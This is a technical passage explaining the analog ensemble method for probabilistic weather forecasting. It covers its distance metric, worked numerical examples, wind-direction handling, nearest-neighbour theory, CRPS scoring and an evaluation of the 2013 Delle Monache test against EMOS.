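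The method takes the square root for each predictor separately, then sums over predictors. Within one predictor, squaring makes a single large difference count for more than several small ones with the same total. A past wind forecast that differs from the current one by 3 m/s at one of three times contributes 3 m/s before scaling, while one that differs by 1 m/s at all three times contributes only 1.73 m/s. The contributions of different predictors add up, so after scaling by σ and the weights, a temperature mismatch counts as much as two mismatches half that size, one in temperature and one in wind.

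### A worked example

In this invented example, the current forecast has winds of 6, 7 and 8 m/s and temperatures of 10, 11 and 12 °C at three successive times. The standard deviations are 2 m/s and 5 °C, and both weights are 1. The archive contains three past forecasts.

| Past forecast | Wind (m/s) | Temperature (°C) | Wind part | Temperature part | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 9 | 12, 13, 14 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
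| B | 8, 7, 6 | 11, 12, 13 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 12 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |

For A, the wind differences are 1, 0 and −1 m/s. Their squares add up to 2, the square root is 1.41 m/s, and dividing by 2 m/s gives 0.71. The temperature differences are −2 °C at all three times. Their squares add up to 12, the square root is 3.46 °C, and dividing by 5 °C gives 0.69. The two results add up to 1.40.

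C is the best match, followed by A and then B. If the method kept two analogs, the ensemble would consist of the winds observed after C and after A. The 2011 method would instead average all three observations, giving more weight to closer matches. With weights inversely proportional to distance, C would count for 47% of the average, A for 29% and B for 23%.

### Why the metric includes neighbouring times

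If the method compares only the middle time, the distances in the example become 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. This reverses the order and makes B the best match. At that time, B's wind matches the current forecast exactly, and its temperature is only 1 °C higher. But the wind is dropping in B and rising in the current forecast. A rising wind may mean that a front is approaching, and a dropping wind that it has passed. A model that often forecasts fronts an hour late will have opposite errors in the two cases.

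The window also changes how good a match C is. Its wind is 1 m/s too strong at every time, so it has the right trend at a slightly wrong level, which the metric still penalizes. A past forecast of 16, 17 and 18 m/s also has the right trend, but it is ten times as far from the current forecast as C is. The larger distance is appropriate because the model's errors in a gale are a poor guide to its errors in a moderate breeze.

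Most users set t̃ to 1, but the length of the window depends on the time step. With forecasts every three hours, as in Clemente-Harding's example, the window contains the forecast time and the times three hours before and after it. With hourly forecasts it spans two hours. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2017), a study of rainfall in France, also used t̃ = 1, but its three values were 24 hours apart, so the window described how the weather changed over two days rather than whether a front was passing.

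A longer time window describes the weather more fully, but it also adds forecast values that have to match. With an archive of fixed length, the best available matches are then less similar to the current forecast at the middle of the window, which is the time being predicted.

### Spread of forecasts or spread of errors

Without σ, the distances in the example would be 4.88 for A, 4.56 for B and 1.73 for C, so B would be closer than A. If the wind were in km/h instead of m/s, the distances would be 8.56, 11.91 and 6.24, and A would again be closer than B. Some scaling is necessary so that the choice of units doesn't determine which past forecasts are similar.

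In their 2013 paper on the analog ensemble, Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues use the standard deviation of the past forecasts at the same place and lead time, as do Fanfarillo and colleagues. Clemente-Harding mentions only the place, as do Taillardat and colleagues. The lead time matters where temperatures swing widely between day and night, because a standard deviation over all lead times would include that swing and make differences in temperature count for too little.

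σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts, which measures how much they vary from day to day. Descriptions of the method sometimes mistakenly call it the standard deviation of the forecast *errors*, which measures how much the forecasts miss by. Temperature forecasts, for example, can vary a lot over a year and still be accurate, and forecasts of light wind can be poor even when they vary little.

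Dividing by the standard deviation of the forecasts scales each difference by how much the forecasts usually vary at that location. A difference of 2 m/s is small on an exposed ridge where forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 m/s, but large in a sheltered valley where the standard deviation is 1 m/s. This scaling does not account for how well the model forecasts each predictor.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the errors would measure differences between forecasts relative to the model's usual errors. This makes some sense because, if a model's temperatures are typically 1.5 °C off, two forecasts 1 °C apart may well describe the same weather, while two forecasts 5 °C apart almost certainly do not. But the scaling gives the most influence to the variable with the smallest errors relative to that variable's normal range, and it may have little to do with the predictand. For example,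 surface pressure is easy to forecast a day ahead, so it could dominate the search for analogs when the predictand is the wind in a valley.

The choice can change the ranking. Suppose the errors in the worked example have a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s for wind and 1.5 °C for temperature. The distances would then be 3.25 for A, 3.04 for B and 1.15 for C. B would again overtake A, because temperature counts for more than before.

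In principle, the weights can turn one scaling into the other. Setting wᵢ to the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the errors, here 1.33 for wind and 3.33 for temperature, gives exactly the error-scaled distances. A user who tunes the weights separately for each place and lead time could therefore start from either definition of σ and reach the same metric. With equal or fixed weights, the definition affects the outcome unless there is only one predictor, in which case the same factor multiplies every distance and leaves the order unchanged.

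None of the versions of the metric described here divides by the forecast error. The closest method predates the analog ensemble. In *Metric adaption for analog forecasting*, Fraedrich and Rückert (1998) adjusted the weights in their distance step by step to reduce a measure of forecast error that the user chooses. Unlike dividing by each predictor's error, this gives a predictor more weight only if doing so improves the forecast of the predictand. They tested the procedure on time series from simple mathematical systems with few variables, which are much easier to search than the atmosphere. Later researchers have tuned the weights of the analog ensemble in a similar way.

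Seasons further complicate the standardization. If the archive covers whole years, the standard deviation of temperature includes the difference between summer and winter. At a place where the standard deviation is 10 °C over the year but 4 °C within a season, a 3 °C difference contributes 0.3 to the distance instead of 0.75. Temperature differences that a local forecaster would think large for the time of year then add fairly little to the distance.

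### Wind direction

Wind direction needs special handling because it is measured on a circle. Directions of 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, but subtracting one from the other gives 340°. With a standard deviation of 90°, this error would raise wind direction's contribution to the distance at one time from 0.22 to 3.8, and the search would reject an almost perfect match.

The remedy is to measure the shorter way round the compass:

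difference = the smaller of |F − A| and 360° − |F − A|

The largest possible difference is then 180°, between opposite directions.

The standard deviation must also account for wind direction being circular. An archive with equal numbers of forecasts of 350° and 10° has an ordinary standard deviation of 170°, although the two directions are only 20° apart. The circular version treats each direction as an arrow of length 1 and calculates the length R of the average arrow. R is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. The circular standard deviation is √(−2 ln R), in radians. In the example, R is 0.985 and the circular standard deviation is about 10°.

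Wind direction also means very little when the wind is almost calm, and measuring the difference the shorter way round does not fix this. A 1 m/s wind from the north and a 1 m/s wind from the south differ in velocity by only 2 m/s. Two opposite winds of 12 m/s differ by 24 m/s, but the direction difference is 180° in both cases.

Replacing wind speed and direction with two components, the west-to-east wind and the south-to-north wind, avoids both problems. The components don't jump at north, and they differ little between forecasts when the wind is light in both. Taillardat and colleagues included wind components among their predictors. With components alone, however, speed is no longer a separate predictor, and wind farm operators often want to know the speed. The user can add it back.

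### The search as a program

In the pseudocode below, d stands for one past run in the archive, h for half the width of the time window (t̃), and M for the number of analogs to keep.

```
for each place p and each lead time t:

    for each predictor i:
        s(i) = standard deviation of past forecasts of i at p and t

    for each past run d:
        if the observation for (p, t, d) is missing, skip this run
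        distance(d) = 0
        for each predictor i with w(i) > 0 and s(i) > 0:
            total = 0
            for j from -h to h:
                if the forecast does not cover t + j, skip this j
                diff = current forecast(i, p, t+j) - past forecast(i, p, t+j, d)
                if i is a direction and |diff| > 180:
                    diff = 360 - |diff|
                total = total + diff * diff
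            distance(d) = distance(d) + w(i) / s(i) * sqrt(total)

    analogs = the M runs with the smallest distances
    ensemble(p, t) = the observations for (p, t) from those runs
```

Some lines handle special cases. The observation may be missing because a sensor failed or because the forecast time is still in the future, as with yesterday's 48-hour forecast. The condition s(i) > 0 prevents division by zero for predictors that never change, such as sunshine at midnight. The first and last lead times have a neighbour on only one side, so the window there is shorter.

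The program always returns M past forecasts, even if none of them resembles the current one. The metric ranks past forecasts by similarity but has no threshold for "similar enough", so in unusual weather the best analogs may be poor.

Fanfarillo and colleagues point out that the program has to calculate the distance from the current forecast to every past forecast. For one place with 72 lead times, 730 past runs, five predictors and three time points, this takes about 790,000 subtractions, which a laptop does in a moment. For a national grid with millions of points, the amount of computation becomes a problem.

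### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance

With a single predictor, the metric is the Euclidean distance over the time window, divided by a constant. With several predictors, it is a weighted sum of Euclidean distances, one for each predictor. The more familiar choice is to standardize all the differences, square and sum them, and take one square root.

For the same invented data, this standardized Euclidean distance is 0.99 for A, 1.46 for B and 0.87 for C, which leaves the order unchanged. Suppose the archive also contains a forecast D, with exactly the right wind (6, 7 and 8 m/s) but temperatures 3 °C too high (13, 14 and 15 °C). Its distance is 1.04 under both formulas. The analog ensemble's 2011 metric therefore ranks D ahead of A (1.04 against 1.40), while the standardized Euclidean distance ranks A ahead of D (0.99 against 1.04). The rankings differ because A is moderately wrong in both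 predictors and D is clearly wrong in one, and squaring across predictors gives more weight to a single large mismatch. The 2011 metric is thus more likely to select a past forecast that fits well in everything but one variable. Whether this is an advantage depends on how much that variable matters for the predictand.

Neither formula takes account of correlations between predictors. If a user includes the wind at 10 m and at 80 m above the ground, which usually rise and fall together, wind effectively counts twice. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

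distance = √( dᵀ S⁻¹ d )

d is the list of differences between the two forecasts, and S is the covariance matrix of the predictors, a table of how much each predictor varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the result is the standardized Euclidean distance.

Suppose that the two winds have a correlation of 0.8. In one past forecast, both are one standard deviation stronger than in the current forecast. In another, the lower wind is one standard deviation stronger and the upper wind one standard deviation weaker. For a single time and weights of 1, the analog ensemble's metric gives both past forecasts a distance of 2. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 for the first and 3.16 for the second, because it accounts for the two winds usually strengthening and weakening together. A stronger lower wind with a weaker upper wind suggests an unusual layering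 of the air, and a forecaster would probably agree that the second past forecast is the worse match.

Taillardat and colleagues found that the 2011 metric outperformed both the Euclidean and the Mahalanobis distance for rainfall at 87 French weather stations. They give no scores for those two distances, so the size of the advantage is unknown. In the same test, even the best analog variant had a worse CRPS than the uncorrected ensemble. The result suggests that the 2011 metric, which is simple, is a sensible default, but it doesn't show that the metric is the best choice for wind or temperature.

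The Mahalanobis distance may have done worse, despite its advantage in theory, because Taillardat and colleagues had too little data for the number of predictors they used. They had more than 60 predictors and four years of daily forecasts. A Mahalanobis distance for 60 predictors at three times needs more than 16,000 variances and covariances, estimated from about 1,460 days. Many of their predictors were also near-duplicates, such as the mean and the median of the same ensemble, so inverting the covariance matrix greatly magnifies small errors in the estimates. The 2011 metric needs one standard deviation for each predictor, and a few months of data are enough to estimate these. The Mahalanobis distance might do better with only two or three predictors and a long archive.

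A limitation of all three distances is that they treat a given difference the same everywhere on the scale. Forecasts of 10 and 12 °C are as far apart as forecasts of −1 and 1 °C, although the second pair may separate snow from rain. Hamill and Whitaker got around a similar problem with rainfall by comparing ranks instead of amounts.

Hu and colleagues raise a related objection. The metric is a linear combination of the predictors, but the predictand may depend on them nonlinearly. For instance, strong sunshine may raise the afternoon wind on a coast when the large-scale flow is weak but make no difference when the flow is strong. A good search would compare sunshine closely when the flow is weak and ignore it when the flow is strong, but the metric gives it the same weight in both cases. The observations partly compensate, because they contain the real effects of sunshine and wind, however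 complicated. To address the rest of the problem, Hu and colleagues replace the formula with a neural network that learns which forecasts to treat as similar.

Hu and colleagues also note that NWP models produce hundreds of variables, while most studies use only a handful in the metric. It is easy to find past forecasts at a small distance when there are few predictors, but those forecasts may not describe the same weather. Using many predictors makes the results depend heavily on the weights, and the number of weight combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

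## From matched forecasts to a probability distribution, and the 2013 test

The analog ensemble treats the observations that followed the selected analogs as possible outcomes for tomorrow. This is exact with an unlimited archive but approximate with a year or two of data, and most of the ways it goes wrong can be predicted with simple algebra.

### Why past observations are a sample of what may happen

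Each past run provides a forecast x, made up of all the predictor values that the search compares, and the observation y that followed. If the model, the climate and the instruments never change, these pairs behave like repeated draws from one joint distribution. The observations from pairs whose forecast is identical to today's are then draws from f(y | x), the distribution of the weather given that forecast.

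With exact matches, tomorrow's observation is one more draw from f(y | x), the same distribution the ensemble members came from. It is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the sorted members, which is the condition for a flat rank histogram, so the ensemble is reliable by construction.

The argument works for a poor model as well as a good one, and it does not require the errors to follow a bell curve. A better model still gives a better analog forecast. Hamill and Whitaker pointed out that as the correlation between forecasts and observations rises towards 1, the distribution sharpens without losing reliability, until it shrinks to a single correct value.

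They illustrated this with 10,000 invented days, each with one forecast value and one observed value. To estimate the chance of a positive observation, they took all the days whose forecasts fell in the same narrow band, 0.5 units wide, and calculated the share with positive observations. Because each forecast was a single number, 10,000 days were enough to provide plenty of matches.

The distribution depends on which variables the search compares. If x is only the forecast wind speed, the ensemble samples the weather given that wind speed, and if x also includes temperature, it samples the weather given both. Each distribution is correct for the information it uses, so leaving out a good predictor makes the forecasts less sharp but keeps them reliable on average. For example, a search that compares only wind speed will mix clear, calm nights with breezy afternoons. Its probabilities of strong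 wind will be right on average over both, but too high for the nights and too low for the afternoons.

### Counting neighbours

In practice, no past forecast is identical to today's. *Learning conditional distributions on continuous spaces* (Bénézet, Cheng and Jaimungal, 2024) gives a small example of this problem. Let x be a random number between 0 and 1, and let y be the average of x and another such random number. Because x can take any value in the range, the same value never comes up twice. Exact matching therefore gives no outcomes for a new x, however many pairs we collect, so we have to accept near matches.

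Statisticians had already solved a version of this problem for ordinary probability densities, which measure how thickly data points lie around a given value. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators* (2016) credits the solution to Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry, who published it in 1965. Take n data points, draw the smallest ball around x that contains k of them, and call its volume V. The share of the data inside the ball is k/n, so the density at x is approximately:

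f(x) ≈ (k/n) / V

The analog ensemble follows from using this estimate twice. Let k be the number of analogs, and let k_T be the number of analogs after which the observed wind exceeded a threshold T. The density of past forecasts near today's is about (k/n)/V. The density of past forecasts near today's that also led to a wind above T is about (k_T/n)/V. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the conditional probability:

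P(y > T | x) ≈ k_T / k

The volume and the archive size cancel, leaving only the fraction of members above the threshold. This fraction is therefore a nearest-neighbour estimate of a conditional probability.

Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry proved that their density estimate converges to the true value if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. A forecaster with a growing archive should therefore use more analogs but a smaller share of the archive, for example 20 analogs from 400 past runs (5%) and 200 from 40,000 (0.5%).

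Bénézet and colleagues proved a similar result for whole conditional distributions and worked out how fast the error shrinks. They measured the error as the average distance that probability must be moved to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. For one predicted quantity and d compared features, their upper bound on the error is proportional to n^(−1/(d + 2)) if k grows in proportion to n^(2/(d + 2)).

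To halve the bound with d features, a forecaster needs an archive 2^(d + 2) times as long, which is 8 times for one feature, 64 times for four, and 16,384 times for twelve. When the archive becomes ten times as long, the best number of analogs rises 4.6-fold with one feature but only 1.4-fold with twelve.

The figure for twelve features is too pessimistic for weather forecasts. Four predictors at three successive times make twelve numbers, but the forecast winds at noon and 3 pm usually rise and fall together, so there are fewer than twelve independent features. On the other hand, the proof assumes that the past cases are independent, and the weather on successive days is not, so a year of daily forecasts contains less information than 365 independent cases would.

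### What imperfect matches do to the ensemble

Bénézet and colleagues divide the total error into two parts. One comes from treating a similar past forecast as if it were today's, and the other from estimating a distribution with a limited number of draws.

Near matches can make the ensemble's spread too wide. Suppose that a model's wind forecasts at some station are right on average and that their errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. For a forecast of 7 m/s, an ideal ensemble would have a spread of 1.5 m/s. But the archive is short, so the search has to accept all the past forecasts between 6 and 8 m/s. The members now differ partly because of the model's errors and partly because the matched forecasts differed. If the matched forecasts are spread evenly over this 2 m/s range, their variance is 2²/12, or 0.33. The members' variance is therefore 2.25 + 0.33 = 2.58, and their spread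 is 1.61 m/s.

The error of the ensemble mean grows too. Suppose a forecaster uses this same ensemble for every day with a forecast between 6 and 8 m/s. The ensemble mean is 7 m/s on all of them, although the best estimate is 6.2 m/s on some days and 7.8 m/s on others. The error of the mean therefore has the same two sources as the spread, and for a large ensemble the typical error is also 1.61 m/s. Spread and error have increased by the same amount, so the ensemble is still reliable.

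The ensemble's resolution has fallen. In forecast verification, resolution means the ability to give different probabilities to occasions that turn out differently, not the spacing of the model's grid. A cruder match lowers resolution further. If the group included all forecasts between 2 and 12 m/s, spread and error would both be 3.25 m/s, more than twice the ideal value, but the probabilities would still be reliable.

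The analog search has a slightly lower error than this but is slightly less reliable, because it builds a separate group around each forecast. Today's forecast is at the centre of its group, so the ensemble mean stays close to the best estimate and its error is still about 1.5 m/s. The spread is 1.61 m/s as before, so the ensemble is about 7% too wide. Near matches should therefore make an analog ensemble slightly too wide in ordinary weather.

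In unusual weather, the search cannot find a set of past forecasts centred on the current one. If today's forecast is 15 m/s and the highest past forecast is 13 m/s, every analog comes from a forecast of weaker wind. The ensemble mean is then too low, and the spread does not account for this bias.

### Too few members and too many

Using more analogs reduces one part of the error and increases the other. *Conditional quantile sequential estimation for stochastic codes* (2015) describes the same compromise for another nearest-neighbour method, in which the estimate is very noisy with few neighbours, but with many it uses values whose distribution differs significantly from the one being estimated.

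For perfect matches, the price of a small ensemble is easy to calculate. Let D be the average distance between two independent draws from the true distribution. The average distance between a member and the observation is also D. The CRPS subtracts half the average distance between members, but a calculation over all M² pairs includes M pairs of a member with itself, whose distance is zero. The subtracted term is therefore ½D(1 − 1/M) on average, and the expected score is:

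expected CRPS = D − ½D(1 − 1/M) = ½D(1 + 1/M)

The factor 1 + 1/M is the penalty for having M members instead of the whole distribution. It makes the score 20% worse with five members, 5% worse with 21 and 2% worse with 50.

A small ensemble can also give unreliable probabilities even if its members are drawn from the true distribution. If an event has a 5% chance of occurring, all members of a five-member ensemble will miss it 77% of the time, and the forecast probability will then be zero. Such an ensemble still has a flat rank histogram, so the problem appears only in the reliability diagram.

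The opposite extreme is an ensemble that contains the whole archive. The search then has no effect, and every day gets the same forecast, which is climatology. *AI-informed model-analogs* (Landsberg, Newman and Barnes, 2025) searches a library of about 10,000 cases from a climate model. The skill of its forecasts falls to zero as the number of analogs approaches the size of the library.

Climatology is reliable if the days being forecast are a fair sample of the archive, but days from one season are not a fair sample of a full year. Suppose a forecaster uses a full year's archive and keeps so many analogs that the ensembles for July include January temperatures. Over a year of forecasts, warm and cold errors would roughly balance. In a summer-only test, most of the observations would fall in the upper part of the ensemble, and the rank histogram would slope. So an ensemble with too many members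 can lose reliability as well as resolution.

### How observations correct bias and add local detail

Because the members are measurements, the method corrects the model's bias without calculating it, and the correction varies with the weather. If the model forecasts too much wind at a station when the flow comes over a ridge, the analogs for such a day come from days with the same flow, when the observed wind was also lower than forecast.

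Solar physicists have applied the same reasoning to the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios* (da Silva, Parlikar and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of about 16,000 predictions for 2010 to 2020, made with a model that predicts a single speed for each time. For each new prediction, the method finds the most similar past cases in the archive and fits a skewed bell curve to the speeds that followed. In May 2010 the model predicted a fast stream, and most of the distribution lay below the predicted speed because the model had often slightly overpredicted streams of that size. The distribution for a few days later had no such shift.

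Their search also compares how well the model has agreed with measurements over the past few hours, because forecasters had told them that recent agreement tends to continue. The analog ensemble's metric compares only forecasts, so it does not distinguish a run that is already going wrong from one that is going well.

The analogs add local detail in the same way that they correct bias. On a clear, still night, cold air drains into hollows, and the temperature in one may be 5 °C lower than the model predicts for the whole grid square. The analogs of such a night are mostly other clear, still nights, so the ensemble consists of readings from the hollow in similar conditions. Meteorologists call this statistical downscaling, which means estimating small-scale weather from a larger-scale forecast. The predictand does not have to be a variable in the model. Hamill and Whitaker note that forecasts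 of temperature and humidity can be paired with observations of a different quantity that depends on both, and an operator could likewise use the measured output of a wind farm as the observation.

Each ensemble member is a past measurement, so it includes instrument error. If an anemometer is accurate to 0.5 m/s, each member has an error of about that size, and so does the observation later used to verify the forecast. The ensemble therefore has the right spread for predicting the instrument's reading, which is slightly wider than the right spread for the true wind. A dynamical ensemble predicts the wind without instrument error, so anyone comparing it with the same readings has to account for that error separately.

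### Five members, step by step

As an invented example, suppose the model forecasts a wind of 7 m/s and the search keeps five analogs. After those five forecasts, the station measured 4.2, 4.9, 5.3, 5.6 and 6.8 m/s.

The ensemble mean is 5.36 m/s, which is 1.64 m/s below the model's forecast, because the model's forecasts were too high on most of the similar occasions. The spread is 0.86 m/s, or 0.96 m/s if one divides by 4 instead of 5 when calculating the variance.

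Counting members puts the probability of a wind above 5 m/s at 3/5, or 0.60, because three of the five members exceed that speed. Another method uses the six slots that the members divide the range of wind speeds into. A new observation is equally likely to fall into any of them, so each has a probability of 1/6.

| Slot (m/s) | Share of the slot above 5 m/s | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
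| 4.2 to 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.9 to 5.3 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 5.3 to 5.6 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 5.6 to 6.8 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Above 6.8 | 1 | 0.167 |

The 5 m/s threshold falls in the third slot, with three quarters of the slot above it. If the probability is spread evenly within the slot, that part contributes 0.75/6, and adding the three higher slots brings the total to 0.625. The rank method also gives more sensible answers at the edges of the ensemble. No member exceeds 7 m/s, so counting members gives a zero probability of exceeding that speed. The rank method gives a probability below 1/6, though the exact figure depends on how the probability is assumed to fall off above the highest member.

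Now suppose the station measures 5.0 m/s. The CRPS for M members, in the form that *ForcingDAS* (2026), a paper on estimating the state of a physical system from observations, uses for its ensembles, is:

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The members differ from the observation by 0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.8 m/s, an average of 0.72 m/s. The distances between the ten pairs of members add up to 11.8 m/s. The double sum counts each pair twice, which makes 23.6 m/s, and dividing by 2 × 25 gives 0.472 m/s. The CRPS is 0.72 − 0.472 = 0.248 m/s. The "fair" version divides by 2 × 20 instead, which lowers the CRPS to 0.13 m/s.

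The model's own forecast of 7 m/s missed by 2 m/s, which is also its CRPS. The ensemble's CRPS was about one-eighth of that. If the wind had been 7.0 m/s, the ensemble would have done worse, scoring 1.17 m/s against 0 for the single forecast.

### The 2013 experiment

Delle Monache and colleagues published the first full test of the analog ensemble in 2013. They had already tried the idea on a US regional model. *Probabilistic Weather Predictions Based on Analog Forecasts* (Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues, 2012) describes a version that took its analogs from a year of that model's forecasts, and compares it with a Canadian dynamical ensemble that used a different model. For the 2013 paper, they took both sides of the comparison from the Canadian weather service, which ran its Global Environmental Multiscale model in two regional versions.

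One was a deterministic forecast with grid points about 15 km apart. The other was the Regional Ensemble Prediction System, with 21 members and grid points about 33 km apart. A global ensemble supplied its members with different starting states and different conditions at the edges of the region, and the model varied its physics at random during each run.

The observations came from 550 surface stations across the contiguous United States and covered the 457 days from 1 May 2010 to 31 July 2011. Delle Monache and colleagues used the last 100 days, starting on 23 April 2011, to test forecasts of wind speed 10 m above the ground and temperature 2 m above the ground, at lead times up to 48 hours.

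Unlike Hamill and Whitaker, they searched only earlier forecasts. According to *Optimization of the Analog Ensemble Method*, a poster by Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues from the same project, the archive for the first test forecast held the 356 runs from 1 May 2010 to 21 April 2011. All runs started at the same hour, so the 21 April run had just completed its 48 hours when the first test forecast began. The archive then grew by one run a day, reaching 455 by the last test forecast. The poster's 21-member analog ensemble used wind speed, wind direction, temperature and surface pressure as predictors. In the 2013 paper, all the weights were equal.

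The paper compared the analog ensemble with two regression methods. Logistic regression used the same 15 km forecast as the analogs, so any difference between these two comes from the method. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) also used logistic regression here, but applied it to the mean and spread of the 21-member ensemble. The analog ensemble and EMOS therefore differ in method, grid and number of model runs. Comparing them addresses the practical question of whether a weather centre would do better to use its computing power for one detailed run or many coarse ones.

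### Results

A reliable 21-member ensemble leaves 9.1% of observations outside its range. The analog ensemble left about 8.0% outside, a missing rate error of −1.1 percentage points. It was therefore very slightly too wide, as one would expect from near matches centred on each forecast. The raw Canadian ensemble was too narrow for both wind and temperature.

A nearly flat rank histogram is weak evidence by itself, because opposite biases at the 550 stations can cancel. According to *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, a U-shaped histogram, which makes an ensemble look too narrow, can also come from biases that differ between situations. The relationship between spread and error is therefore more informative. Delle Monache and colleagues found that the analog ensemble captured the flow-dependent behaviour of the errors, meaning that its spread was larger in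 the kinds of weather where forecast errors were larger. An ensemble that used the right average spread every day could pass the rank histogram test without this property.

The 2013 test measured skill in forecasting the probability of particular events, including wind above 5 m/s, a gentle breeze, and above 10 m/s, which makes small trees sway and is uncommon at most stations. The analog ensemble was at least as good as both regressions in skill and in value, which measures how much a user would gain by acting on the forecasts.

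The 10 m/s threshold is the harder of the two, including for a regression. Suppose the wind at a station exceeds 10 m/s at a given hour on 2% of days. An archive of 356 days then contains about seven such cases for that station and lead time, and the regression has to fit its curve to them. The analog ensemble fits no curve, but it depends on the same seven cases, because its members can exceed 10 m/s only if the observations did.

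### The computing cost

The analog ensemble and the logistic regression needed less computing on the day of the forecast than EMOS because they used one model run instead of 21. That run had a finer grid, so it still took about half as much computing as the whole ensemble, according to the poster.

A rule of thumb gives the same result. If grid points are 2.2 times closer together, there are 2.2 times as many in each horizontal direction, and the model also has to take 2.2 times as many time steps. The computing rises by 2.2³, or about 10.6. One 15 km run thus costs about as much as 11 runs at 33 km, which is half of 21. (The rule ignores the finer model's extra vertical levels.)

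| Method | Model runs needed for each forecast | Cost relative to the 21-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| EMOS | 21 at 33 km | 1 |
| Analog ensemble | 1 at 15 km | about 1/2 |
| Logistic regression | 1 at 15 km | about 1/2 |
| Analog ensemble from the coarse model | 1 at 33 km | 1/21 |

The last row shows a variant in which Delle Monache and colleagues took the analogs from a single run of the 33 km model. This version of the method requires the least computation, and it gives the analog ensemble the same grid spacing as EMOS.

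These figures exclude the archive. A centre that already runs and stores a 15 km forecast every day needs no extra runs to build one. A centre that has just changed its model would have to wait a year or run hundreds of reforecasts. However, EMOS also needs past forecasts, and 21 times as many runs.

### How much the design can support

The most obvious objection is that the grids were unequal. A 15 km model represents hills and coastlines better than a 33 km model, so EMOS may have performed worse because it started from poorer forecasts. The poster includes a useful check on this, in which Delle Monache and colleagues built hybrid ensembles by taking five members of the 33 km ensemble and finding several analogs for each. The hybrids needed about a quarter as much computation as the full 21-member ensemble. They could outperform it even after it was corrected with the same archive by shifting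 each member to remove bias and stretching it to adjust the spread.

So analogs improved on the dynamical ensemble even when both used the coarse model. But the pure analog ensemble from the single 15 km run did best, which means that the finer grid helped as well. In the abstract for their 2013 poster, *Optimization of the Analog Ensemble Method*, Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues suggest that much of the method's strength may come from representing small-scale weather and its uncertainty. On this view the finer grid counts in the method's favour, since the method frees the computing power a centre needs to run it.

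The test period is a more serious limitation. Its 100 days ran from late April to the end of July, so the results include no winter storms, cold-air outbreaks or autumn gales. The 550 stations and 100 days give 55,000 pairs of forecast and observation for each lead time, but far fewer independent weather situations, because a front crossing Ohio affects dozens of stations at once and a heat wave can last a week. Small differences in skill between the methods could easily change in another summer.

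The short archive affected some test forecasts more than others. A forecast for June 2011 could draw on one earlier June, but a forecast for late April 2011 could draw only on the weeks just before it and on May 2010, because the archive contained no earlier April. The archive also grew by 28% between the first and last test forecasts. A system in steady operation with several years of forecasts would probably do better.

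Equal weights probably also hurt the analog ensemble's scores. The search gave surface pressure as much weight as wind speed even when the predictand was wind, while the regressions fitted their coefficients to the archive. Later work tuned the weights, so the 2013 scores fall short of the best the method can do.

The Canadian centre also changed the vertical levels of the 15 km model during the archive period. This violates the method's assumption that past and present forecasts come from the same model with the same errors. An analog from before the change may reflect how the old version behaved in similar weather, and the forecasts from May to July 2010 were the most likely to be affected because they were the oldest. The logistic regression had the same problem. The change is unlikely to have produced the analog ensemble's advantage over EMOS, and more likely reduced it.

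Delle Monache and colleagues also ran the method with a shorter archive. A shorter archive could help if it excluded forecasts with outdated errors, but it also leaves fewer candidates to search. In this data set, cutting the oldest forecasts would also have removed the only earlier summer. Such a run cannot separate the effect of the model change from the effect of having less data.

A remaining doubt about the method is whether it can capture how quickly forecast errors grow on a particular day. When small differences in the starting state are about to grow quickly, the runs of a dynamical ensemble diverge and its spread increases. The analog ensemble uses only one model run for the day. Two days may have the same forecast of 7 m/s even though the forecast is secure on one and could easily be wrong on the other. If the predictors do not distinguish the two days, both get the same ensemble.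 Eckel and delle Monache (2015), in *A Hybrid, Analog-NWP Ensemble*, acknowledge that the analog ensemble may have a limited ability to capture this error growth.

They tested this with a larger hybrid on the same stations and dates. It combined ten members of the 33 km ensemble with analogs for each, and needed about as much computing as the single 15 km run (Eckel and Delle Monache, 2015, *A Hybrid, NWP-Analog Ensemble*, slides for that talk). Some past dates matched several of the ten members. Counting those dates more than once worked better than removing the repeats, because it automatically gave more weight to the best matches.

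For strong winds 30 hours ahead, the hybrid had somewhat too much spread and was less reliable than the pure analog ensemble, with less resolution. For low temperatures it was about as good. This difference fits the Canadian ensemble's behaviour, since its spread gave some indication of the size of temperature errors but not of wind errors. Eckel and Delle Monache concluded that a hybrid can beat the analog ensemble, perhaps where the dynamical ensemble represents the day's uncertainty well, but that it is unpredictably prone to too much spread. They judged that the pure analog ensemble is probably the better choice because it is easier to tune and can use a finer grid.

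## Choosing predictors, weights, ensemble size and archive length

The 2013 test compared four forecast variables with equal weights, kept 21 analogs and searched about a year of past forecasts. Later researchers varied all these settings. The settings interact because each added matching requirement makes good matches rarer in an archive of fixed length.

### Which variables to compare

An extra predictor helps if it carries information about the predictand that the others lack. For a station behind a ridge, wind direction helps because it shows whether the ridge shelters the station that day. An irrelevant predictor makes the forecast worse because the search selects analogs partly for how well they match it, and those analogs match the relevant predictors less closely.

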